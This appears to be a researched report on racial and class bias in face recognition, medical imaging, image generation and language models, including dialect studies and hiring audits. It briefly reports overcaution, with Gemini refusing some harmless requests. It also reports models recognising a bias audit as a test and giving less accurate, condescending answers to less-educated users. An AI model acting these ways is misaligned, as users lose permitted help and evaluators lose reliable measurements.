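In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a watch theft he had not committed. It was the first widely known wrongful arrest in the United States to result from face recognition. Software had matched a still from a shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. Police then showed a set of photographs that included Williams's to a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft itself, and she picked him out. Her choice added little independent evidence, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and someone comparing him with the same video was likely to see that resemblance too.

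The Federation of American Scientists notes that the known cases have mostly involved people who are not white, though a white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail because of a false match. The Federation also describes a retail chain whose staff confronted customers, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl, because of false matches. False positive rates were higher in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities. Federal regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

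Known cases are a poor guide to how often face recognition leads to wrongful arrests, because people may never learn that software led the police to them and the records are incomplete. As of November 2025, UK forces had not reported any wrongful arrest from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey.

Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. They held him for almost ten hours. Choudhury has a beard and thought the man in the video looked about 18. Thames Valley Police told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". In public, the force denied that the arrest was unlawful and attributed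 it to officers' own visual comparison after the software's match. Both the software and the officers could have contributed to the mistaken arrest.

His photograph was in the database because police had wrongfully arrested him in 2021, when he was the victim of an attack. If police arrest innocent members of one group more often and keep their photographs, more people in that group risk future false matches, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

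### How well people check the matches

The government's *Summary* relies on human review to keep the software's bias from affecting investigations. The laboratory tested the software without that review, so its results don't measure how well the review works.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues asked people to find a target's face in candidate lists from a passport system. Participants made errors more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist examiners with extensive training did 20 percentage points better. The task is hard because the software has already removed people who look clearly different from the target.

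Reviewers can catch most wrong matches without changing the ratio of errors between racial groups. If they reject nine in ten wrong matches, whatever the person's race, then at a threshold of 0.8 the number of wrong matches left per 10,000 searches for people not in the database falls from 550 to 55 for Black suspects and from 4 to 0.4 for white suspects. The ratio could even grow, because people tend to be worse at telling apart unfamiliar faces of another race, so a mostly white police force might miss more of the errors involving Black and Asian people.

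In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, reported on how forces check retrospective matches. Bot Mutiny, summarising coverage in the Guardian, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and some did not gather enough other evidence before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the match and took inappropriate action. Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which make the results less reliable. CaraComp adds that police did not always record their use of the software, which makes it harder to find out later why someone became a suspect.

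These findings contradict the official assurance that the existing checks reliably protect the public, but they do not provide an error rate for human review.

### The replacement software and the planned law

The Home Office chose an algorithm from the company Idemia for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on the algorithm's own scale. It found the right person in all 3,513 searches and returned no wrong candidates when that person was absent.

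Differences appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people. At a threshold of 2010, where the overall FPIR was 5%, the laboratory reported significant differences only by age. This is a clear improvement on the Cognitec software, which had large racial gaps at a lower overall FPIR of 2.7%.

The perfect result comes from testing the same 401 volunteers with clear pictures and 180,000 reference images. None of the 60 Black women had a false match, but the true false match rate for Black women could still be as high as 5%. A database of 19 million images also contains many more lookalikes, and poor footage lowers the scores of correct matches, so there may be no threshold that avoids both false matches and missed matches in real searches.

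The Home Office originally expected the new algorithm to be in use in 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, it instead promised that forces could start using a new retrospective algorithm in 2027. It called the algorithm, which it did not name, "highly accurate and without bias". If this is the Idemia algorithm, the laboratory's results support that description only at some thresholds and under test conditions.

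The same announcement set out plans for a law on police face recognition. A legal code of practice would set standards for all forces, and police technology would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. An independent watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing regulators.

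A requirement to test the software would not by itself have prevented the 2024 reversal, when the council changed the threshold but kept the same algorithm. The rules would also need to cover the threshold, the size of the database or watchlist, and the quality of the pictures police submit. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether each use of the technology was acceptable and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament when he published the statement on 17 November.

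## Bias in medical, household and generated images

A model built to detect pneumonia in X-rays can pick up information about a patient's race, even though, unlike face recognition, it isn't meant to tell people apart. A model learns any pattern in its training images that helps predict the label. When the pattern has no real connection with the task, researchers call this shortcut learning. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes models that predicted pneumonia by learning where the X-rays came from.

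Suppose half the X-rays come from a hospital where 30% of them show pneumonia, and half from one where 1% do. A model that recognises only the hospital would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it with probability 0.78, counting ties as half. This probability is called the area under the curve (AUC), and Blattner and Nelson used it to measure credit scores. Within either hospital, the model's AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Race or poverty can work as a shortcut in the same way if it leaves a trace in the image and is correlated with the label.

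### Reading race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans. Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Models trained on one hospital's chest X-rays also worked on chest X-rays from other hospitals.

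The researchers then looked for the cue, by predicting race from other facts about the patients and by degrading the images.

| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray without bone density information | about 0.95 |
| Chest X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
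| Blurred chest X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

Some models could still predict race from images so heavily filtered that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square made almost no difference, and six of the nine were each enough on their own for an AUC above 0.8.

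Gichoya and colleagues never isolated the cue that let their models predict race, but later work suggests that it comes from how hospitals take and process the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite evidence that the angle of the X-ray contributes a lot, and that a simple count of light and dark pixels can reveal race. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses software to describe differences between sets of X-rays, also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. However, Gichoya and colleagues' models still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so differences between hospitals or machines cannot be the whole explanation.

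X-rays also contain some information about patients' class. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) predicted patients' type of health insurance, a proxy for class in the United States. The AUC was about 0.70 in one dataset and 0.68 in another, and they found that age, race and sex were unlikely to explain the result. An AUC of 0.70 is too low to identify one person's insurance reliably, but a model trained to detect disease could still use the signal.

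### Whether disease models use race

A model can contain information about race without using it to diagnose disease. To check for it, researchers take a trained disease model, leave its internal features unchanged and train a new final layer to predict race from them. Banerjee and colleagues did this with a model trained only to detect disease and could identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. But Sutariya and Petersen cite work in which disease models contained about as much racial information as a model trained on ordinary photographs. Some of this information may be there simply because the features describe the image in detail.

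*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that models may use race as a shortcut. Among models that detect fluid around the lungs, those that held more information about race also had larger racial gaps in missed diagnoses, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation does not prove this, since some training settings might increase both the information about race and the gaps.

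### Missed diagnoses

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models to mark X-rays as "no finding" and counted how often ill patients received this result. In a Boston dataset of about 370,000 images, the models missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients, women, people under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate of missed diagnoses was even higher for some patients who belonged to more than one of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for white women.

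The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the models were not making more mistakes of every kind about them. The study's labels are a weakness, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. If doctors overlooked a disease, the patient would be labelled healthy, and a model that also overlooked it would appear to be right. The groups also differ in age and illness. According to Sutariya and Petersen, racial gaps of this kind tend to disappear once researchers adjust for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

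*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the threshold. The study tested 117 chest X-ray models on the Boston data and a dataset from Stanford. Within each hospital, no model had a significant racial difference in AUC. When all patients shared one threshold, however, false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models in Boston and 54 in Stanford. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease in Boston, and 6 in Stanford.

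For Boston patients under 40, the models typically wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' disease-free X-rays and 28% of white patients'. They correctly flagged 50% and 70%, respectively, of the X-rays that showed the disease. If ill and healthy patients' scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, these rates imply an AUC of about 0.78 or 0.79 for both groups. The models could therefore separate ill from healthy patients about equally well in both groups, but they gave Hispanic patients lower scores overall, so a smaller share crossed the threshold. This calculation is rough because the percentages are medians across many models.

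Across all ages, the study found no significant racial difference in missed disease at either hospital. In Boston, a gap in AUC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, so smaller differences could have gone unnoticed.

The evidence on class is less clear. Within hospitals, false alarm rates differed significantly by type of insurance in 116 of the 117 models, but in only 18 when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar ages. Much of the original difference probably involved Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. Patients on Medicaid and those with private insurance had similar age profiles, so age alone may not explain why Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a higher rate of missed diagnoses among Medicaid patients.

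### Corrections that do not carry over

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston data, some in the ordinary way and others with methods meant to reduce gaps between groups. These methods reduced the gaps on new X-rays from the same source. For enlarged hearts, for example, ordinary models' rates of missed diagnoses differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some corrected models closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

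The researchers then tested the models on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic trait tested, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in another three the relationship was only weakly positive.

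A move to another hospital can change each group's error rate by a different amount:

gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + (change for group 1 − change for group 2).

One model trained on Stanford data missed disease about equally often in women and men. In Boston, its miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap of about 3 points that nobody could have detected from the Stanford data alone.

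Models chosen for holding the least demographic information had smaller gaps elsewhere than models chosen for having the smallest gaps in Boston. Cropping the X-ray to the lungs is a simple way to remove some of this information. When Sutariya and Petersen did this and tested the model at a second hospital, the AUC for predicting race fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed. The racial gap in diagnostic AUC fell from 0.078 to 0.068 there, but rose slightly at the hospital that supplied the training data.

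### Vision-language models and radiologists

Newer systems learn from X-rays paired with written reports, so they do not need a separate label for each disease. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared one such system, CheXzero, with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or more accurate, but its rate of missed diagnoses differed more by race, sex and age than theirs did.

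The racial comparison with radiologists included few Black patients. About 5% of the images in the full Stanford dataset show Black patients, so a typical sample of 666 would include about 36, and not all of those would show the disease being tested for. The researchers also tested CheXzero on the much larger Boston dataset, where it again missed disease more often in Black patients, but that test did not include radiologists. A new layer they trained on CheXzero's features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, whereas radiologists who tried to judge race from the same X-rays did little better than guessing.

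All these studies used stored images, so they do not show how much the bias affects patients. A radiologist may catch a model's mistake, but *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a committee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which wrong AI output led radiologists to make wrong decisions about mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays. To find out whether such mistakes widen racial or class gaps in care, researchers would have to follow patients after a hospital starts using the software.

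By May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. Yang and colleagues note that the agency does not require developers to test their AI models on data from other hospitals.

### Household objects and income

Object recognition tests can measure class more directly. The Dollar Street collection contains photographs of everyday objects, such as toothbrushes and armchairs, from homes around the world, and records each household's income. Researchers ask a system to name the objects and compare its accuracy across income levels.

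*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six systems, including commercial ones from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found that all six were substantially more accurate on objects from richer homes. The same object can look different in a poor home, where soap may be a plain bar instead of a pump bottle, and training sets contain few pictures of the versions found in poor homes. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, an essay on AI ethics, notes that many training images come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users live mostly in rich Western countries.

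A later study, *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), examined the cause in more detail. Annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical pictures of each object and recorded differences in features such as pose, size and style. Researchers can then test whether a system fails because the object itself is different or because, for instance, something partly hides it. The remedies differ, since adding more pictures of plain soap bars would not help a model that fails on partly hidden objects.

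*Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) applied the income test to CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. It also cites studies that identified low-income US neighbourhoods from street photographs, so such photographs can act as a proxy for poverty.

These tests date from 2019 to 2023, and image models have improved greatly since then, so the results do not show how large the income gap is today. The effect of a mistake on people also depends on how the model is used. A wrong tag on a holiday photo does little harm, but a similar mistake could matter in an app that describes a room to a blind person.

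### Measuring bias in generated images

An image generator has no single correct picture of "a nurse", so researchers cannot count its errors in the usual way. Instead they repeat a prompt many times, classify the people in the images and compare the result with a reference population:

representation gap = group's share of the images − group's share of the reference population.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared the gender of people in images from four generations of the open model Stable Diffusion with US workforce statistics. The researchers made 100 images for each of 20 occupations with each model, 8,000 in all. Men appeared in 76% of the images overall and in 58% of those for historically female occupations. On average, the models underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points relative to the workforce figures. The newer models were not consistently better, and one, SDXL,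 was slightly more skewed than an older version.

Race is harder to measure than these figures suggest. A generated person has no self-described race, so a person or another model has to label it from appearance, and the model may have its own biases. Suppose a classifier labels 20% of the Black faces as white and 5% of the white faces as Black. If a company raises the true share of Black faces from 10% to 40%, the measured share rises only from 12.5% to 35%.

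The choice of reference can matter even more. If 70% of the doctors in a generator's images look white, it over-represents white people compared with a workforce that is 60% white and under-represents them compared with one that is 80% white. A company with users in many countries has to decide which country's workforce to match, if any. Matching today's figures reproduces existing inequality, while showing every group equally often may misrepresent the occupation.

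### From too little variety to too much

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Federico Bianchi and colleagues generated images from prompts that mentioned occupations and personal traits but not race or gender. The images exaggerated existing racial and gender disparities, and explicitly asking for people who did not fit stereotypes had a limited effect.

Google's Gemini showed the opposite fault in February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 or the founding fathers of the United States received pictures that included Black and Asian people, and Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The company explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. A picture of a present-day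 nurse could reasonably reflect any of several populations, but a picture of a particular historical group leaves much less choice, so a single rule could not work for all prompts.

More recent models can still produce results at opposite extremes. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared neutral prompts with prompts that asked for diversity. The table shows the share of people who looked white in images from two of the five models tested.

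| Model and occupation | Neutral prompt | Diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Google Imagen 4.0, chief executive | 100% | 0% |
| Google Imagen 4.0, software engineer | 100% | 10% |
| Google Imagen 4.0, nurse | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-2 Image, chief executive | 90% | 30% |
| Grok-2 Image, software engineer | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-2 Image, nurse | 70% | 0% |

Race also varied with job status in the images made from neutral prompts. Imagen's chief executives and software engineers all looked white, whereas its nurses all looked Asian. But the researchers made only ten images for each prompt and used only three racial categories (Asian, Black and white). Even if all ten people look white, the true share for that prompt could be as low as about 70%. The results are therefore more reliable for large differences between prompts than for exact shares.

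These audits count who appears in the pictures. They do not test whether seeing the pictures changes how people treat applicants, patients or customers, so they are evidence of representational harm but not of unequal decisions.

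## How language models respond to dialect and other signs of race and class

Text, like images, contains signs of race and class, such as dialect, spelling and the clubs a person mentions. A language model can respond to these signs because it learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. If writers of that text often put insults next to imitations of a dialect, the model becomes more likely to produce those insults after any text in that dialect, even if the text doesn't mention race.

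### Associations between words

Language systems represent each word as a vector, called an embedding, and words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. *AI biases as asymmetries* describes embeddings as a record of which words occur together. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues used these similarities to look for stereotypes with their word-embedding association test. Ahmad and colleagues explain that the test is based on cosine similarity, a score that face recognition software often uses to compare two templates.

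The test compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as first names common among white and Black Americans, with two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word w,

s(w) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B.

The effect size is then

(average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s across X and Y).

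Suppose the names in X have an average similarity of 0.30 to pleasant words and 0.20 to unpleasant ones, and the names in Y have 0.24 and 0.26. The average of s is then 0.10 for X and −0.02 for Y. If the standard deviation of s is 0.08, the effect size is 0.12 ÷ 0.08 = 1.5, a strong association. But a stereotype in the embeddings may have little effect on what a model does, and companies often keep their models' embeddings private.

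### Why a model can pass a bias test

Question-answering tests examine a model's output instead. BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social bias, includes many that leave out the information needed to answer them. One asks which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. The right answer is that there is not enough information. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* that GPT-4 gave that answer to 98% of such questions.

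A score that high leaves almost no room to detect further improvement. It is also weak evidence about decisions in which "not enough information" is not an option, such as who gets an interview. Models may also recognise the questions as tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the same application under several names, then asked what the request was for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, without being steered towards that answer. The study could not establish whether recognising a test changed their decisions.

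Bai and colleagues, whose study a journal published in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, designed less obvious tests. They gave eight models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or group labels beside each. With the names Julia and Ben and a list of wedding and office words, the measure is

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1.

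The bias score is 1 if every choice a model makes fits the stereotype and 0 if the choices show no pattern. GPT-4 scored 1 when it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Across eight models, bias was significant for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Racial bias was strongest for the words "black" and "dark", which have negative meanings unrelated to race. It was weaker for African and Arabic names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names.

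The researchers also had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial post. When GPT-4 did the word task and a decision task in one prompt, each extra point of bias in the word task multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, its answers to the word task could have influenced the decision, because both were part of the same text.

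GPT-4 showed less bias when prompts asked about one person at a time. For example, when asked whether a female student should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. Comparing people may reveal a bias that separate judgements miss, but it can also exaggerate a slight preference because the model has to give someone the worse option.

### The dialect experiment

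Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested language models without mentioning race. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and translations of those tweets into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation began "I am so happy when I wake up". They also tested unrelated tweets in AAE and standard English, because people who speak different dialects often write about different things.

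The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective x, the association with AAE in the paired tweets is

average of log [P(x | AAE version) / P(x | standard version)].

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the AAE version and 0.1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the adjective is more probable after AAE.

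The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For three of the five, the adjectives most strongly associated with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Those words were among the five that Americans most often chose to describe African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. When the prompt named African Americans, the models' adjectives were much more positive.

When tested with the same method, the models also made biased decisions about jobs and crimes. The jobs they least associated with AAE, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly required a degree, while cook, soldier and guard were among those they most associated with it. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death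 penalty in 27.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 22.8% when it was in standard English. No court would decide a case on a tweet alone, so these results show that dialect can influence a model's verdict, but not how much it would do so alongside real evidence.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models on other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and on deliberately garbled text, and found that a general reaction to unusual or faulty English could not account for the results. Each of eight grammatical features of AAE, such as "ain't" or leaving out "is", produced negative stereotypes on its own.

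The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further using people's ratings of its answers. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only AAE text | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Associations with the named group improved sharply, but the small change for dialect was not significant. This comparison covers only one pair of models, which may differ in other ways. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism and train against it, but the usual human-feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

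### Tests on newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, ran a similar test on 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of short texts, each pair with the same content in AAE and in standard English. The table shows how much more or less often they answered yes for the AAE version.

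| Judgement | Average gap, percentage points | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The gap in professional tone may partly reflect formality, since many people would call "ain't" unprofessional whoever wrote it. Formality explains the gaps in intelligence and anger less well. Törnberg built the texts from a list of AAE features, so they may contain more of these features than ordinary writing does.

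When Törnberg used first names instead of dialect to signal race, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. An employer who tested only names could conclude that a model favoured Black applicants, and miss a much larger penalty for those who write in AAE.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate Hofmann and colleagues' paired tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated the AAE versions worse, and the gap usually grew when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap grew by 52% on average. One of the three models was a version of Llama, and the effect was weaker in some other Llama versions.

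These tests support the finding that models judge people more harshly when they use AAE, at least in models released up to 2025. The evidence that naming a group hides the bias is more mixed. In side-by-side comparisons, two of the models Kondapally and colleagues tested showed a larger gap when the prompt named the dialects. When the models rated tweets separately, naming the dialect reduced the gap in two models. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found unfavourable associations with African Americans in all its models even when the prompt named the group. Training against open prejudice may work for some models and phrasings but not others, and a model that has learned not to insult Black people may still disparage their dialect.

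### Moderation and the filtering of training text

The same bias affects software that detects abusive posts. 2019 studies by Maarten Sap and colleagues and by Thomas Davidson and colleagues found that hate speech classifiers were more likely to flag text in AAE. Classifiers learn from posts that people have labeled offensive or harmless, so they can pick up this bias from annotators who are unfamiliar with a dialect and mistake a friendly expression for an insult.

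If annotators wrongly mark 5% of harmless posts in standard English as offensive, and 10% of those in African American English (AAE), a classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will flag harmless AAE posts twice as often as harmless standard English ones. Developers who test the classifier against labels from the same annotators will find no errors, so they need new labels from people who know the dialect.

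Newer language models can moderate text without training on labelled posts, but Törnberg's results suggest that this doesn't remove the bias against AAE, since 18 of the 19 models rated it as more toxic.

Filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of African American language from training text, according to research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026). The dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. *Dialect vs Demographics* also cites a study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce answers people prefer. The reward models were 4% less accurate on average for texts in African American language and often scored such texts lower. Human-feedback training could therefore teach a model to avoid the dialect as well as open racism.

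### Dialect, schooling and other signs of class

Dialect can also be a sign of class. In one experiment cited by Hofmann and colleagues, listeners judged a Black speaker to be more working class and less educated when he spoke AAE than when he spoke standard English. A test that uses AAE therefore cannot fully separate a model's associations with race from those with class.

German dialects are a useful comparison because stereotypes about their speakers mostly concern rural life and schooling. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models using 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects and their translations into standard German. The models were given one text of each kind and had to match the two writers with two options, such as jobs as a psychiatrist and a farmworker. In decisions about schooling, GPT-5 Mini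 chose the stereotypical match about 19 times in 20. Adding random errors to standard German generally produced less bias than dialect did, so faulty spelling alone does not explain the result.

Larger models usually showed more bias than smaller ones from the same family, and naming the dialect usually increased the bias. The high rate for GPT-5 Mini is partly due to the test's design, which did not let models recommend the same job to both writers. Even a weak association could determine nearly every choice if nothing else distinguished the two writers.

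Some studies tell the model a person's class directly. In one that Haq and Saldías describe, researchers put short user biographies before questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 gave fewer correct answers to users described as having less education or weaker English, withheld information from them more often, and were more likely to sound condescending. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and real users seldom describe their schooling before asking a question, so the size of the effect in ordinary use today is uncertain.

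The class bias measured in a model can depend on which sign of poverty a prompt mentions. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of emergency triage in which mentioning homelessness led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, but mentioning insurance status did not. They also cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which using different signs of the same group membership changed both the size and the direction of the measured bias. A model that treats insured and uninsured patients alike may therefore still show class bias in response to other signs of poverty.

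Tests of how models respond to addresses have been less informative. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models ranked applicants equally when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The study used matched neighbourhoods, so the result doesn't show how the models would treat an address in a poor area.

### Identity in anonymised résumés

Employers sometimes remove names, nationalities and languages from résumés to prevent discrimination. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether the remaining text still reveals an applicant's background. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, all listing only English as a language. The versions differed only in a section on community work, activities and interests. This section either suggested that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese, or gave no sign of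 background.

Nine models then chose one of the five groups or "cannot determine". They identified the intended group 76% of the time overall and every time when the signs were explicit. With subtle signs, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models. An employer who tests anonymisation only with explicit signs could therefore wrongly conclude that all models infer background equally well. Deleting the whole section would remove the signs, but also any relevant experience in it.

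The models could infer applicants' backgrounds, but this had little measurable effect on their assessments. On a scale from 0 to 100, minority and Anglo applicants' scores differed by less than 0.13 points. When the models had to choose between a minority and an Anglo applicant, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths rule's limit of 0.8. The gap disappeared when they could declare a tie, which most models did at least 94% of the time. Chen and Xiao attribute the low ratio to the test's design, partly because models tended to pick whichever résumé came first. The gap could still matter if an employer makes a model pick one of two equally good applicants.

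A language model can also add signs of identity when it writes a résumé. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, combined 30 anonymous German job profiles with 40 male and female names, half German and half Turkish, and had several models write a résumé for each combination. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple classifier could still reliably tell whether a résumé had been written for a man or a woman, though it was much less successful at telling whether the name had been German or Turkish. Because the profiles were the same for every name, the gender difference came from the models, which used ordinary, gender-neutral words at different rates for men and women. Deleting clubs and hobbies would therefore not remove it.

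## Testing language models with matched applications

Researchers can test whether a model acts on signs of race or class by giving it two applications that are identical except for one such sign, usually the name, and comparing its decisions. This is called a matched-application audit. A consistent difference between the decisions must come from that sign. The method began with job applications to human employers, but it also works for loans, medical triage and housing recommendations.

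### Field experiments with employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name that sounded either white or African American. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for an interview. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more than those with African American-sounding names.

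In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, with four pairs of Black and white names for each job. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. The rate was roughly 25% for white names and 23% for Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

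The racial gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

### Designing a test for a model

Testing a language model is much cheaper. Young and Matthews audited 17 models and spent less than $15 on access to the ones they did not run themselves. But the result can depend heavily on how the test is designed.

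One choice in designing these tests is how to signal race. Most audits use names, and they need several for each group because a model may react to one name for reasons unrelated to race. In Young and Matthews's study, a small model called Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than white men's. The average difference was 0.13 points on a ten-point scale when the white man was called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 when he was called Todd Walsh. A test that used only Greg Baker would have suggested a bias against white men.

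The applications also have to be borderline. If the applicants are all excellent, a model will accept everyone and the name can't make a difference. Each group must receive equally good applications, which is easy to get wrong. In one part of their audit, Vohra and Ravikiran found that applications with Black names scored 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but this was because their own schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under different names, the difference almost disappeared.

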